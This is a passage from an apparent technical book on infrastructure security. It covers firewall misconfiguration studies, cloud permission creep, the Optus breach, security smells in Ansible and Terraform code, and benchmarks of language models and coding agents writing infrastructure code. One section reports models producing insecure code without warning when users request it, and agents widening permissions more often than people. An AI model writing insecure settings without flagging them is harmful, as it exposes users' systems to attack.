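In a larger study, Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, used 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco's PIX. This time there were 36 possible errors, and the full list in Wool (2009), *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, includes direct access to databases from outside. About 42% of the firewalls let in Microsoft's file-sharing services, a common route for internet worms at the time. With a new complexity measure, *FC*, that worked for both makes, the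 relationship was

errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(*FC*) − 10

For a Check Point firewall, *FC* is the number of rules multiplied by the number of network connections, plus the number of named objects. A firewall with 100 rules, 4 connections and 600 objects has an *FC* of 1,000 and an expected 14 errors out of 36. At an *FC* of 10,000, the expected number is 22.

The link between complexity and errors held in both samples, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that complexity makes administrators more error-prone. Wool counted each type of error once, however many rules contained it, so a longer list is more likely to contain each type even if its administrators write every rule with the same care. Wool recommended replacing one large firewall with several small ones. By the formula, splitting a firewall with an *FC* of 1,000 into two of 500 would give about 12 errors in each instead of 14 in one. Each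 network would be somewhat safer, but administrators would have more errors to fix in total.

The rule sets also came from organisations that had paid for an audit or bought analysis software, and these may have had worse firewalls than most. Wool disclosed this, along with having cofounded the company that sells the software. The data are now more than twenty years old, but large rule sets have remained in use since then. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) describes a firewall at a computer science chair of the Technical University of Munich that had about 2,983 rules in November 2013, more than any in Wool's first sample. It generally protected internal machines from outside access, but with many exceptions.

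Neither of Wool's studies followed a firewall over time, so they don't directly show rules widening, though the first offers one clue. Check Point had changed its default settings in a way that should have removed up to five of the 12 errors, but the average number of errors fell only from 9.63 to 7.17. Wool attributed this to customers keeping their old rule sets, including the insecure settings, when they upgraded.

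The best recent data on cloud permissions come from Yeboah-Duako and Datta, who studied 789 open-source serverless applications, which are built from short programs that run on AWS on demand. Their software analysed each application's code to determine which permissions it needed, then compared these with the permissions its policy granted. In 47.7% of the applications, the policy granted more than the code needed. The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1. One anonymised application had 126 permissions for an image-recognition service that its code never called.

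These applications came from public repositories with at least ten stars on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and a company's private systems may be better or worse. The analysis can also miss calls made through third-party code, which would make some needed permissions look unnecessary. The study covers only one point in time, so it doesn't show whether an application with 9 permissions received them all on its first day or accumulated them over years.

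Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) tracks access keys, the long-lived credentials that programs use to sign in. Among AWS user accounts with an active key, the share with one older than three years rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. The share rose from about 17% to 29% for Google Cloud's equivalent, but fell from about 17% in 2024 to 13% for Microsoft's. These figures cover only customers of Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring and security products and so has a commercial interest in finding problems.

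The growing share of old keys seems more likely to come from organisations issuing keys without retiring old ones than from organisations issuing fewer new ones. If they were issuing fewer, the share of accounts with a key older than one year should have risen too. For AWS it was 59% in 2025, according to SecurityBrief Australia's *Cloud security advances as ageing credentials put firms at risk* (2025), and the 2026 figures imply 57%. Some organisations do seem to be issuing fewer keys, since 54% of those that deploy to AWS from GitHub's automation service now use only short-lived credentials for it, up from 37% in 2024. Some have also tightened access, and the share of Datadog's AWS customers that restrict it to trusted accounts or networks rose from 40% to 55% in a year.

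*Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) surveyed 129 organisations using passive measurement and found three with a database port reachable from the internet. It also found a subdomain pointing to a cloud resource that no longer belonged to anyone, which a stranger could have claimed. An open port doesn't prove that an outsider could log in, and the survey doesn't show how the ports came to be open.

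### The Optus breach

In September 2022 an attacker obtained the personal data of more than 9.5 million current and former customers of Optus, an Australian telecoms company. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the industry's regulator, later sued Optus in the Federal Court. The account below follows ACMA's allegations to the court.

Optus had an interface that let programs request customer records, with an access control that limited who could use it. In September 2018, Optus released a reviewed and tested code change that accidentally weakened this control, letting callers bypass it. In June 2020, two web domains leading to the interface became reachable from the internet. According to iTnews' *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error*, Optus noticed the error in August 2021 and fixed it on its main domain. It did not "detect or fix that same issue"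 on the other domain, according to the regulator's statement, quoted by Cyber Daily.

The second domain sat "dormant and vulnerable to attack for two years" although Optus had no need for it, according to the regulator's complaint, quoted by Mi3. The attacker got in through this domain by what the regulator called "a simple process of trial and error". Optus took the domain down only after the breach. The company publicly confirmed that the attacker had exploited a vulnerability caused by an old coding error.

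The breach began with a coding error, so it is only partly a case of permission creep. According to the regulator's dates, the faulty control became exposed to the internet almost two years after the error, when a separate change put the domains online. At any time in the following two years, Optus could have closed the attacker's route by removing a domain it didn't use, even without finding the error.

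### Why removing access is itself risky

The remedy is to remove access that nobody needs, so that each person or program has only the permissions its work requires. This is called the principle of least privilege. It is hard to apply because someone must first find out which access is unneeded.

AWS shows when an identity last used its permissions, and *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends checking this regularly and revoking unused permissions. AWS can also generate a minimal policy from a log of recent activity, though the same paper warns that the result may be too strict. Private DevOps, a consultancy, notes that the records omit reads of stored files, among other gaps, and that the generated policy draws on at most 90 days of activity. Suppose the shop runs a program each January that reads the past year's orders for its tax return. An engineer who checks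 in October sees no use in 90 days and removes the permission. The program then fails in January, when the tax return is due and the engineer may have left.

Better tools reduce this risk without removing it. In *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, D’Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024) present a tool that uses access logs to trim AWS policies. When they tested the trimmed policies on requests they had withheld from the tool, the policies still allowed them. This is good evidence that the tool handles new requests that resemble old ones, but it doesn't show that the January program would keep working if the log contains no January requests. Reading the code instead of the log would find that program, but can miss other things. Yeboah-Duako and Datta deployed trimmed policies for some of their applications, tested 31 functions, and found that trimming had broken one.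 It made a call through third-party software that their analysis hadn't seen. The sample is small, but at that rate an organisation with a thousand functions would break about 32.

Removing a rule or policy can also widen access by accident. Deleting the office network's deny rule allowed a shadowed allow rule to take effect, and removing a permissions boundary can have a similar effect. When traffic passes through several firewalls, Al-Shaer and colleagues advise removing an allow rule from all of them, because otherwise some firewalls will allow traffic that others block.

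Mistakes in changing firewall rules can have severe consequences. On 18 September 2025, three years after the breach, an outage stopped some Optus customers from reaching Australia's emergency number. Optus attributed it to "human error" during a firewall upgrade, according to Mediaweek. Like a clean-up, an upgrade involves changing rules that live traffic depends on. ACMA (2026) alleges that Optus broke its emergency-call obligations on 1,005 occasions. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 for each contravention, according to techpartner.news' *ACMA takes Optus Mobile to court over 2025 Triple Zero outage*. Optus has therefore faced court action both for leaving access through an unused domain in place, which caused no visible trouble for two years, and for an outage that began with work on a firewall and cut off emergency calls the same day.

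Engineers can make removals less risky by making them easy to reverse. For instance, they can deactivate an access key for a few weeks before deleting it, so that if a program fails, someone can restore the key in a minute. But the shop would need to wait until after January to learn whether the removal affects the tax program, and someone would then have to remember to finish the removal.

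## Security smells and defects in infrastructure code written by people and by language models

A reviewer had to look at five changes together to see the path from the internet to the shop's orders. Many other flaws in infrastructure code sit on a single line, where a person or a program can spot them without knowing much about the rest of the system. A security smell is a recurring code pattern that suggests a security weakness but does not prove one. *IntelliSA* (2026), a paper on a smell detector, distinguishes smells from vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. A defect is any fault that needs repair, whether or not it affects security. A misconfiguration is a setting that is wrong for the system it controls, and the line that sets it may look normal.

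The ten lines below are for Ansible, a tool that runs a list of tasks on machines. They prepare the shop's database server, and the comments mark three smells.

```
- hosts: database
  vars:
    db_password: "sunflower42"                    # 1
  tasks:
    - get_url:
        url: http://files.example.com/backup.tgz  # 2
        dest: /opt/backup.tgz
    - lineinfile:
        path: /etc/postgresql.conf
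        line: "listen_addresses = '0.0.0.0'"      # 3
```

The first smell is a password that anyone with access to the files can read. The second is a download over an unencrypted connection, which lets someone on the network swap the file for another. The third makes the database listen on every network address the machine has. The repair changes only the marked lines:

```
    db_password: "{{ vault_db_password }}"        # 1 from an encrypted file
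        url: https://files.example.com/backup.tgz # 2 encrypted connection
        line: "listen_addresses = '10.0.0.7'"     # 3 one private address
```

The third smell is harmless while the machine has only its private address and the firewall allows connections only from the two web servers. If someone later attaches the machine to a second network, the database will accept connections there too, even though nobody has edited this line.

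### Seven smells, then nine

For *The Seven Sins* (2019), Rahman, Parnin and Williams read 1,726 Puppet scripts and identified seven security smells. They wrote a detector called SLIC and ran it on 15,232 scripts from 293 open-source repositories. It found 21,201 smells, about 1.4 per script, and 1,326 of them were hard-coded passwords.

*Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up study, repeated the exercise for two other tools. The researchers read 1,956 scripts and found two more kinds of smell, shown in the last two rows of the table. They then ran a new detector, SLAC, on 50,323 scripts from 813 repositories. It reported 46,600 smells (0.9 per script), including 7,849 hard-coded passwords.

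| Smell | Typical code | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded secret | A password or private key in the file | Anyone who reads the file can use it |
| Empty password | A password field set to "" | Anyone can log in |
| Weak cryptography | MD5 or SHA-1 protecting data | Attackers can break the protection |
| Administrator by default | A new account with full privileges | One stolen account opens everything |
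| HTTP without TLS | An address starting with http:// | Others can read or alter the traffic |
| Invalid IP binding | A service listening on 0.0.0.0 | Strangers may be able to reach it |
| Suspicious comment | "TODO: close this hole" | It points attackers to a known weakness |
| No integrity check | A download with no checksum or signature | The machine installs an altered file |
| Missing default case | A choice between options that ignores unexpected values | An odd input skips the intended setting |

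The repaired Ansible file still has a smell from the longer list, because nothing checks that the downloaded file is the expected one. The comment smell can be useful to detect, though it may look trivial. For example, it would have helped if a detector had found "TODO: remove after import" next to the contractor's entry in the shop's firewall file.

Smells can remain in code for years. In *The Seven Sins*, a hard-coded secret lasted as long as 98 months, and the median lifetime was 20 months. These figures may understate the exposure, since version control keeps the old file, and a password deleted from the code still works until someone changes it.

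To find out whether developers thought the smells mattered, the researchers filed bug reports for 1,000 randomly chosen smells in each study. Developers answered 212 of the reports in the first study and agreed with 148 (70%). In the second, they answered 94 and agreed with 65 (69%). These rates may overstate agreement among all developers, because most didn't reply, and people who answer a stranger's bug report probably care more about security than those who ignore it. The open-source scripts may also never have run on a machine that mattered, so the smell counts are better evidence of how people write infrastructure code than of how many systems were exposed.

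### Eight kinds of defect

Security accounts for only part of what goes wrong. Rahman, Farhana and colleagues (2020), in *Gang of Eight*, examined 1,448 code changes that fixed defects in Puppet scripts belonging to OpenStack, an open-source cloud project. They sorted the defects into eight categories:

- Conditional defects are errors of logic. One script reported the same status whether a database check had succeeded or failed.
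- Configuration data defects are wrong values, such as an incorrect network address that made a deployment fail.
- Dependency defects involve a missing or incorrect file or package.
- Documentation defects are errors in comments and instructions that lead people to make mistakes.
- Idempotency defects make a script behave differently when it runs again.
- Security defects include a script that printed an administrator's password in a log.
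- Service defects stop the machine from providing a service properly.
- Syntax defects break the rules of the language.

The researchers then automatically classified about 80,000 changes from 291 repositories and found that wrong configuration data was the most common defect. These defects can be hard to find because a wrong value is often valid code. *Gang of eight* (2021), a summary for programmers from It Will Never Work in Theory, describes how its writer once set a timeout to 07 seconds instead of 70 and spent three days looking for the problem.

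When the researchers surveyed 66 practitioners, the category with the most agreement was idempotency, the only one of the eight specific to infrastructure code. Running idempotent code a second time changes nothing, which is the property Burgess wanted from repair operations. Suppose an engineer at the shop gives web-1 access to the database with this command, which adds a line to the end of a file:

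```
echo "allow web-1" >> /etc/db-access.conf
```

A script that appends a line to a file gives the right result on the first run but adds a duplicate on the second. If a tool re-applies the script every hour, the file will contain 24 copies after a day. The duplicates may be harmless, but a script that creates a new database password on every run could lock out the web servers the second time. Testing such scripts once on a new machine won't reveal the problem. It is safer to add the line only if it is missing, as Ansible's lineinfile task does.

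Idempotency defects can cause machines to drift apart without any manual change. Two servers with the same defective script will differ if one has run it ten times and the other a thousand.

*A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code* (2025) found the same eight categories in code for the newer tools Terraform, Pulumi and AWS's Cloud Development Kit (CDK). Its conference abstract, *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code Scripts*, reports that the study covered 447 open-source repositories and 94 private projects from an e-commerce company and a financial one. Security and idempotency defects were infrequent but persistent.

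### How detectors work and how often they are right

The simplest detectors apply pattern rules. SLAC, for example, splits a script into names and values. A rule might then report a hard-coded secret wherever a name contains "password" and the value is ordinary text. That rule would catch "sunflower42" in the shop's file. It would also wrongly report `password_file: /etc/keys`, where the value is only a file location, and it would miss a password stored under the name `db_pw`.

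Each tool has its own language, so the first detectors needed separate versions for Puppet, Ansible and Chef. *GLITCH* (2022) translates all three languages into one shared representation and looks for the nine smells there, so each rule only has to be written once.

Data-flow analysis traces a value from where a script sets it to where the script uses it. If one file sets `x: "sunflower42"` and another sets the database password to `x`, neither line looks suspicious alone, but tracing `x` reveals the hard-coded password. GASEL, a 2023 detector for Ansible, works this way. Data-flow analysis takes more effort than pattern matching, and it fails when the value comes from outside the files.

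Researchers judge detectors by precision, the share of reports that are correct, and recall, the share of real smells the detector finds. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

Language models can also detect security smells. In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 430 files from GitHub, of which 341 contained smells. When simply asked for a security analysis, GPT-4o found 42% of the smells and Gemini found 51%. The F1 scores were 58% and 66%, which imply that roughly 90% of the smells each model reported were real. Step-by-step instructions raised the F1 scores to 89% and 74%. Both models have since been superseded, so these figures probably understate what current models can find.

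A detector can correctly report a smell in code that contains no mistake. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, built a detector for sustainability smells, which are patterns that suggest wasted computing resources or code that is hard to maintain. Two of the researchers checked 116 of its reports and confirmed 114, a precision of 98%, but they did not measure recall. In 28 of the 114 confirmed cases, the code or the project included a reason for the choice, such as a law that required keeping logs for a year.

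Security scanners have the same problem. Two widely used scanners, Checkov and Trivy, compare infrastructure code with lists of recommended settings. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) ran both on code written by language models. The most common Checkov failures were for storage areas that did not send event notifications or keep a copy in another region. The shop might reasonably decide that its product photographs need neither. A file that fails Checkov may therefore still be safe to use, which matters for many of the scores below.

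Experts also disagree with one another. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) asked three security practitioners to rate, among other things, how relevant various deployment tasks were as tests of security, and their agreement on relevance was barely better than chance. Better detectors are therefore unlikely to end arguments over false alarms, because people want different things from detectors.

### Does generated code work, and is it secure?

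IaC-Eval, a 2024 benchmark, was an early large test of whether language models could write Terraform. It had 458 tasks, each with a description in plain English and a set of rules for checking that the code matched it. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) reports that GPT-4 solved 19.36% of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 86.6% on a test of ordinary Python programming.

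Jouini updated 186 of the tasks for recent versions of Terraform. Terraform checks that each answer is valid code and then tries to produce a plan from it, and another program tests whether the plan matches the request. GPT-4o passed all three checks on 41.4% of the tasks, and the newer GPT-5.4 passed them on 62.4%. Of GPT-5.4's 70 failures, 28 were invalid code, 14 were code that Terraform couldn't plan, and 28 produced a plan that didn't do what the task required.

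Access to tools raised scores more than switching to the newer model did. When GPT-4o could search Terraform's documentation, its score rose from 41.4% to 70.4%. With up to three further attempts after seeing the error messages, it reached 84.4%, well above GPT-5.4 without tools. Tests in which a model answers once from memory are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent performs when it can read documentation and try again.

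Many of the remaining failures came from missing information. After retries, 14 of GPT-4o's answers still failed the last check, but only 3 failed when Jouini let the model read the rules used for checking. Engineers have the same problem when a colleague knows an important rule but hasn't written it down, such as the shop's rule that its web servers should be in different data centres.

Most work on infrastructure code involves changing code that already exists. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 100 such changes to code for AWS's CDK. For each task, a model received a project of about ten files, made the requested change, and passed if its code satisfied all the tests. The best of the 20 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 34% of the tasks, and DeepSeek R1 on 24%. The paper appeared in June 2026, but its models date from 2025 or earlier and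 their makers have since replaced them, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what models can do. The tasks are still closer to daily operations than writing a new file from a description.

None of these three tests measures security. Vargas and colleagues measured it with 17 tasks involving storage, encryption keys and private networks on AWS. They gave seven models six versions of each task and asked for five answers to each version, or 510 answers per model. Some versions didn't mention security, some gave general advice, and the most detailed listed the identifiers of the scanners' checks. The table gives the results for the three largest models. The paper calls one model Claude Opus 4, but the paper's records give the identifier of Opus 4.5.

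| Measure | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid code, all 510 answers | 80.4% | 78.6% | 85.3% |
| Terraform could make a plan, valid answers only | 88.5% | 75.6% | 73.1% |
| Passed Trivy, most detailed security prompt | 92.5% | 79.2% | 16.4% |
| Passed Checkov, most detailed security prompt | 23.1% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

GPT-5.4 wrote valid code most often and did worst on both security measures. When the prompt did not mention security, no file from any of the three models passed Checkov, and only 11 passed Trivy. This is good evidence that the models did not apply the scanners' recommendations unless asked, but weaker evidence that the files were dangerous, because a single warning about a missing backup copy was enough to fail Checkov.

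Giving GPT-5.4 the scanners' findings and having it revise its files once raised the share of valid files that passed Trivy from 17.7% to 61.4%. Only 2.8% passed Checkov after the revision. Vargas and colleagues suggest that Trivy's findings usually concern one setting of one resource, whereas passing Checkov often requires adding new parts, such as logging or encryption keys.

A pass rate depends heavily on what counts as a pass. An older study, *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025), tested models on 153 AWS tasks and reports that over 70% of the files complied with security policies. Vargas and colleagues cite 8.4% for the same benchmark, after several rounds of feedback. The two figures may measure different things. A file with a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent checks has only a 12% chance of passing them all, so a model could pass most checks and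 still produce few files that pass every one.

Models may also follow unsafe instructions without objecting. Firouzi and colleagues wrote 89 requests that invited insecure code, for example by asking for encryption with an outdated method. Only 7% of the answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were secure. 75% of GPT-4o's answers and 56% of Gemini's contained a smell and no warning. When the requests also said that the code should be secure, the share of secure answers rose to 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini. These contradictory requests had no ideal answer, but the models could have warned the user.

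### How one flaw reaches many systems

Engineers usually start by copying a colleague's template or using a module, which is a reusable block of infrastructure code that many projects can refer to. Suppose a company's template for a database server makes the database listen on 0.0.0.0, and forty teams copy it. Someone then has to find and fix the smell in each copy. If the teams refer to a shared module instead, one edit can correct the smell for all of them once they move to the new version, but a bad edit would spread to them the same way.

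Language models copy from examples too. Vargas and colleagues included an example file in half of their prompts. The example was secure, but it declared variables, such as a server's name, without giving them values, and the models did the same. Terraform cannot make a plan until every variable has a value, so the number of answers it could plan fell from 200 to 163 for Claude, from 177 to 126 for Gemini and from 185 to 133 for GPT-5.4, out of 255 each. The mistake did no damage, because Terraform stopped and asked for the missing values. But Terraform would have accepted a copied insecure setting, such as a login port open to everyone, without an error.

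People and coding agents tend to introduce flaws in the same projects. Barrak and colleagues compared 2,645 pairs of changes, each with one change by a coding agent and one by a person, made in the same repository at about the same time. Both changes introduced a sustainability smell in 95 pairs, whereas about 28 would be expected if smells were spread at random. Project habits are a likely cause. The most common smell was keeping Terraform's state file on a local disk instead of in shared storage, and if a project has always done this, the next contributor will probably do it too. However, the two changes in a pair may also have involved similar work, so the result doesn't prove that contributors copy existing practice.

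A popular language model can spread weaknesses in the same way as a shared template. If thousands of engineers ask the same model for a storage area and accept its usual settings, they will all get the same weaknesses, even though their organisations share no code. Shaw suspects that different models share some of these weaknesses, because they were trained on public code in which overly permissive settings are common. One attack may therefore work against many organisations.

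### Are models worse than people?

Most of these benchmarks test only models, although people also write insecure infrastructure code. To compare the two, Shaw ran three scanners on 1,196 files from 12 model set-ups and 634 files written by people. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since superseded. Shaw compared only files of similar size, because small files have more warnings per resource than large ones. Every set-up's files had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many warnings per resource as the human files. The ratio was 4.9 for files with one resource and 1.4 for files with twenty or more, though the 1.4 could be due to chance.

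Several features of the study make the true gap uncertain. Of the 100 tasks, 52 asked for something insecure, such as a server with a login port open to the internet, so code that did what was asked was bound to be flagged. Excluding these tasks, by Shaw's classification, reduces this problem and still leaves a gap of 2.4 to 3.9 times. The human-written files Shaw collected were for different tasks, and many were teaching examples.

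Errors in counting resources may matter even more. Shaw warns that the software undercounted resources in some generated files. It found an average of only 0.9 in files for CloudFormation, AWS's own format. Undercounting inflates the number of complaints per resource and makes large files look small. In Terraform, where the count was most reliable, generated files had 4.60 complaints per resource and human ones had 2.75, a ratio of about 1.7. That ratio is probably too low, because it isn't adjusted for the generated files being much larger, which should have lowered their rate. The study makes it likely that generated files drew more complaints than human examples, but its main result, a ratio of 3.5, is not reliable.

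Changes submitted to real projects allow a fairer comparison. Barrak and colleagues collected 349,156 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse) that touched infrastructure code, from 49,241 repositories between January 2025 and May 2026. They call agents that submit changes under their own names "disclosed agents". They call an agent "silent" when a developer submits the change and only a note in the project's history shows that an agent helped write it.

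| Author | Share of pull requests | Median lines changed | Accepted | Compared with people in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57.1% | 71 | 78.9% | |
| Silent agents | 8.0% | 302 | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Disclosed agents | 3.1% | 247 | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |
| Automation bots | 31.8% | 26 | 51.8% | 29.9 points lower |

Within the same repositories, silent agents' changes are not accepted more often than people's. Their overall acceptance rate is higher because projects that use them accept more changes from everyone, including 86.2% of those from people. Acceptance is also a poor measure of quality. More than half of the refused agent changes had no stated reason, and maintainers may look harder at a change when they know that an agent wrote it. Bots have a low acceptance rate mostly because newer updates replaced their routine ones before anyone accepted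 them.

In the matched pairs, 10.4% of the agents' changes and 10.3% of the people's introduced a sustainability smell. This is strong evidence that agents and people introduced these smells at similar rates, at least in public AWS projects. But these smells concern waste and maintenance, and a change could avoid all of them and still open a database to the internet. Neither this study nor Shaw's compares the security of agents' and people's work on the same tasks in the same projects. The evidence suggests that models write less secure code than people when nobody asks for secure settings, but it doesn't establish that the changes people accept from agents are less secure than the ones they write themselves.

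Agents' changes are about four times as large as people's. Disclosed agents created new infrastructure in 34.0% of their changes, compared with 21.4% for people. Creating infrastructure introduced a sustainability smell about 40% of the time, whether an agent or a person did it. Silent agents widened someone's permissions in 14.2% of their changes, compared with 9.8% for people, although classification errors could explain the difference. If later studies confirm that agents widen permissions more often, permission creep would be faster in projects that rely on them.

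Agents also change related kinds of configuration. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) analysed 33,596 agent pull requests, of which 8,031 changed files in YAML, a format that many tools use for settings. Changes that combine a program with the infrastructure it runs on are rarer. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found them in about 4.5% of agents' pull requests, and found that projects had more difficulty integrating them.

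Agents can add to the number of flaws by making more changes, even if they are no worse than people per change. In the matched pairs, agents introduced 400 sustainability smells and removed 166, while people introduced 416 and removed 204, so both left the code with more smells than they found. Agents submitted fewer than 100 infrastructure changes a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026, nearly a quarter of that month's total. The number submitted by people also grew, so the agents' changes added to people's changes rather than replacing them.

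## How drift is detected and repaired

A scanner can find a hard-coded password by reading the files alone. To find divergence drift, a tool also has to query the provider to see what is running. It can query only the resources it is set up to check, which explains much of what drift detectors miss.

### How Terraform compares code with reality

Suppose an engineer at the shop opened the database to any address last night through the console, and a colleague runs the plan command this morning. Terraform goes through five steps, as HashiCorp describes them:

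1. It reads the code, which allows only web-1 and web-2 to connect.
2. It reads the state file, which links the name database_firewall to the provider's identifier for that firewall, say sg-0b31.
3. It queries the provider for the current settings of sg-0b31 and every other resource in the state file, and updates a copy of the state in memory.
4. It compares the updated copy with the code.
5. It lists the actions that would remove the differences.

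In simplified form, the colleague sees this:

```
~ database_firewall
    allow_from: [web-1, web-2, any address] => [web-1, web-2]

Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

Terraform presents the difference as a correction to make. The output doesn't show who added the entry or why.

Terraform misses anything that someone created outside Terraform, because the queries in step 3 start from the state file. It also ignores settings that the code leaves out. HashiCorp's *Continuous validation* lists both as limits of its drift detection and gives user accounts created by hand as an example.

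| What happened | What the plan proposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed a setting that the code specifies | Change it back | The reason for the change |
| Someone changed a setting that the code leaves out | Nothing | The change |
| Someone deleted web-2 | Create a new web-2 | Any data that was only on the old one |
| Someone created web-3 by hand | Nothing | The whole server |
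| Someone deleted the firewall group and made a new one by hand | Create another group | The group made by hand |
| The state file is lost | Create everything again | Everything already running |

Last night's entry counts as a changed setting because the shop's engineers listed the permitted sources inside the firewall rule. Terraform also lets engineers define each permitted source as a separate resource. If they had done that, the new entry would be a resource outside the state file, and the plan wouldn't show it.

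A provider may forbid changes to certain settings, such as the disk image from which a server started, once a resource exists. If one of these settings has drifted, Terraform corrects it by destroying the resource and creating a new one. Engineers can mark a resource so that Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy it. They can also tell Terraform to ignore a setting, which makes sense for the number of servers that an autoscaler controls. In HashiCorp's example, the ignored setting is the disk image, so Terraform reports that the infrastructure is up to date although the server runs a different image from the one in the code.

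### When the state file is wrong

By default, Terraform keeps the state file and a backup of its previous version on the engineer's own disk, according to HashiCorp. Losing that disk can mean losing both. KodeKloud, a training site, describes a configuration with five virtual machines whose state file is inaccessible. The machines keep running, but Terraform can no longer match them to the code, so it would plan to create five new ones. If an engineer applied that plan, Terraform would duplicate some resources and fail to create others because their names were taken. The deletion of DataTalks.Club's production systems, covered in the section on agents with cloud access, also began with a missing state file.

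Two engineers can damage the state file by applying changes at the same time. Both runs start from the same version of the file, and the one that finishes last overwrites what the other saved. Resources created by the run that finished first then drop out of the file, according to the informal wiki grokdatum. They keep running and costing money, but later plans don't include them. The usual remedy is to keep the file in shared storage with a lock, so that only one run can change it at a time.

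The state file can also be intact but out of date. イーゴリ (2024), in *Terraformで管理するAWSリソースを手動で作り直してしまった場合 (terraform import)*, describes a firewall group that someone had recreated by hand. The new group had a new identifier, but the state file still held the old one. Terraform found nothing under the old identifier, so it planned to add a group. Importing the existing group fixed this by recording its new identifier in the state file.

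Even with a correct state file, Terraform can report drift that hasn't happened if it checks the wrong place. In HashiCorp's *Use refresh-only mode to sync Terraform state*, the reader creates a server in one AWS region, then changes a setting so that Terraform checks a different one. Terraform reports that the server "has been deleted" and proposes to drop it from the state file, even though the server is still running. An older command, which HashiCorp now discourages, would have updated the file without first showing the proposed change.

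### Scans, logs and continuous synchronisation

A plan only finds drift when someone runs it. HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Terraform, can run the comparison on a schedule. HashiCorp's example is a check 24 hours after the last apply or the last check, whichever is later. If changes happen at random times, a daily check finds them after 12 hours on average. It won't find an entry that an engineer adds and removes between checks, although an attacker may have used it in the meantime.

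More scanning also means more alerts, and people start to ignore them. Bhagvanthakur's tool, tfdrift, uses about 60 rules to sort differences into four levels of severity. Changes to firewalls and permissions are critical, while changes to labels are low. Of the 62 changes in the trial, the tool rated 17 as high or critical, including seven of the eight security changes. Bhagvanthakur gives this as 94%, but seven out of eight is 87.5%, and eight cases are too few to show much about how the tool would perform on other systems. Rating label changes as low is risky in organisations whose access policies depend on labels. At first, 80% of the separate Terraform projects in the trial couldn't be scanned because their variable files were missing. Automatic detection of those files cut this to 15%.

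Audit logs can fill some of these gaps. Cloud providers record the requests that change a customer's infrastructure, whether they come from Terraform, the console or a script. A log can therefore show a server created by hand, a change that lasted two hours, and the account responsible. But most log entries don't record changes. In the largest project that Yang and colleagues used to test their tool NSync, drift scenarios produced an average of 3,736 log entries each, of which about eight recorded a change. Entries can also arrive out of order.

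CloudFormation, AWS's own IaC tool, long had a weaker preview than Terraform's. Engineers describe resources in a template, and a standard change set lists the differences between the new template and the last one deployed, without checking the resources' actual settings. In November 2025, AWS introduced drift-aware change sets, which compare the new template, the last deployed template and the actual settings (AWS, 2025).

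AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets* gives an example of why the third source matters. A team deploys a small program with 128 MB of memory. During an outage, an engineer raises it to 512 MB through the console. Another developer, unaware of this, later sets the template to 256 MB. A standard change set shows memory going from 128 to 256 MB, which looks like an increase, but deploying it would halve the actual memory and could bring the outage back. The drift-aware version shows all three numbers, so the developer can change the template to 512 MB before deploying.

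AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* lists the feature's exceptions. The feature ignores settings that AWS manages for the customer, such as the number of servers in an autoscaling group. It cannot read the current values of passwords and other secrets, so it compares against the previous deployment instead. It does the same for unsupported resource types, and the 27 exceptions listed by name include several kinds of access policy. If one team's template attaches a permission to a role that another team's template defines, the second team's change set can treat the permission as drift and remove it.

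Continuous synchronisation is the most thorough approach. Argo CD is a controller that keeps programs on a Kubernetes cluster in line with files in Git, a version control system. According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, it checks for differences at least every three minutes by default. With automatic synchronisation on, a new version of the files triggers an update. A manual change to the cluster does not, unless the team also turns on self-heal, which makes Argo CD try to restore the recorded settings after five seconds. Argo CD also doesn't delete resources removed from the files unless the team turns on pruning. With these defaults, a team can run Argo CD and still accumulate drift.

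### Revert, write back or rebuild

A team can revert a change, write it into the code, or replace the drifted resource with a new one built from the code. Terraform also lets an engineer record the new settings in the state file without updating the code, but Terraform will still propose to undo the change in the next ordinary plan.

Reverting suits changes nobody wants to keep. In another of AWS's examples, a developer opens a login port through the console to investigate a fault and forgets to close it. A standard change set doesn't show the open port because the template hasn't changed, but a drift-aware one finds the port and closes it.

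The same action can undo an emergency fix. Suppose the shop's database runs out of connections on a sale day, and an engineer raises the limit from 100 to 200 through the console. The next morning, a colleague edits a server's label and runs a plan, which lists both the label change and a return to 100 connections. If the colleague is in a hurry, they may approve both, and orders will start to fail again. If the limit were in a cluster where Argo CD had self-heal on, Argo CD might reverse the fix within seconds, without anyone seeing a plan first. In 2016, automation reversed a manual change this way during maintenance at Reddit and caused an outage, which the next section describes.

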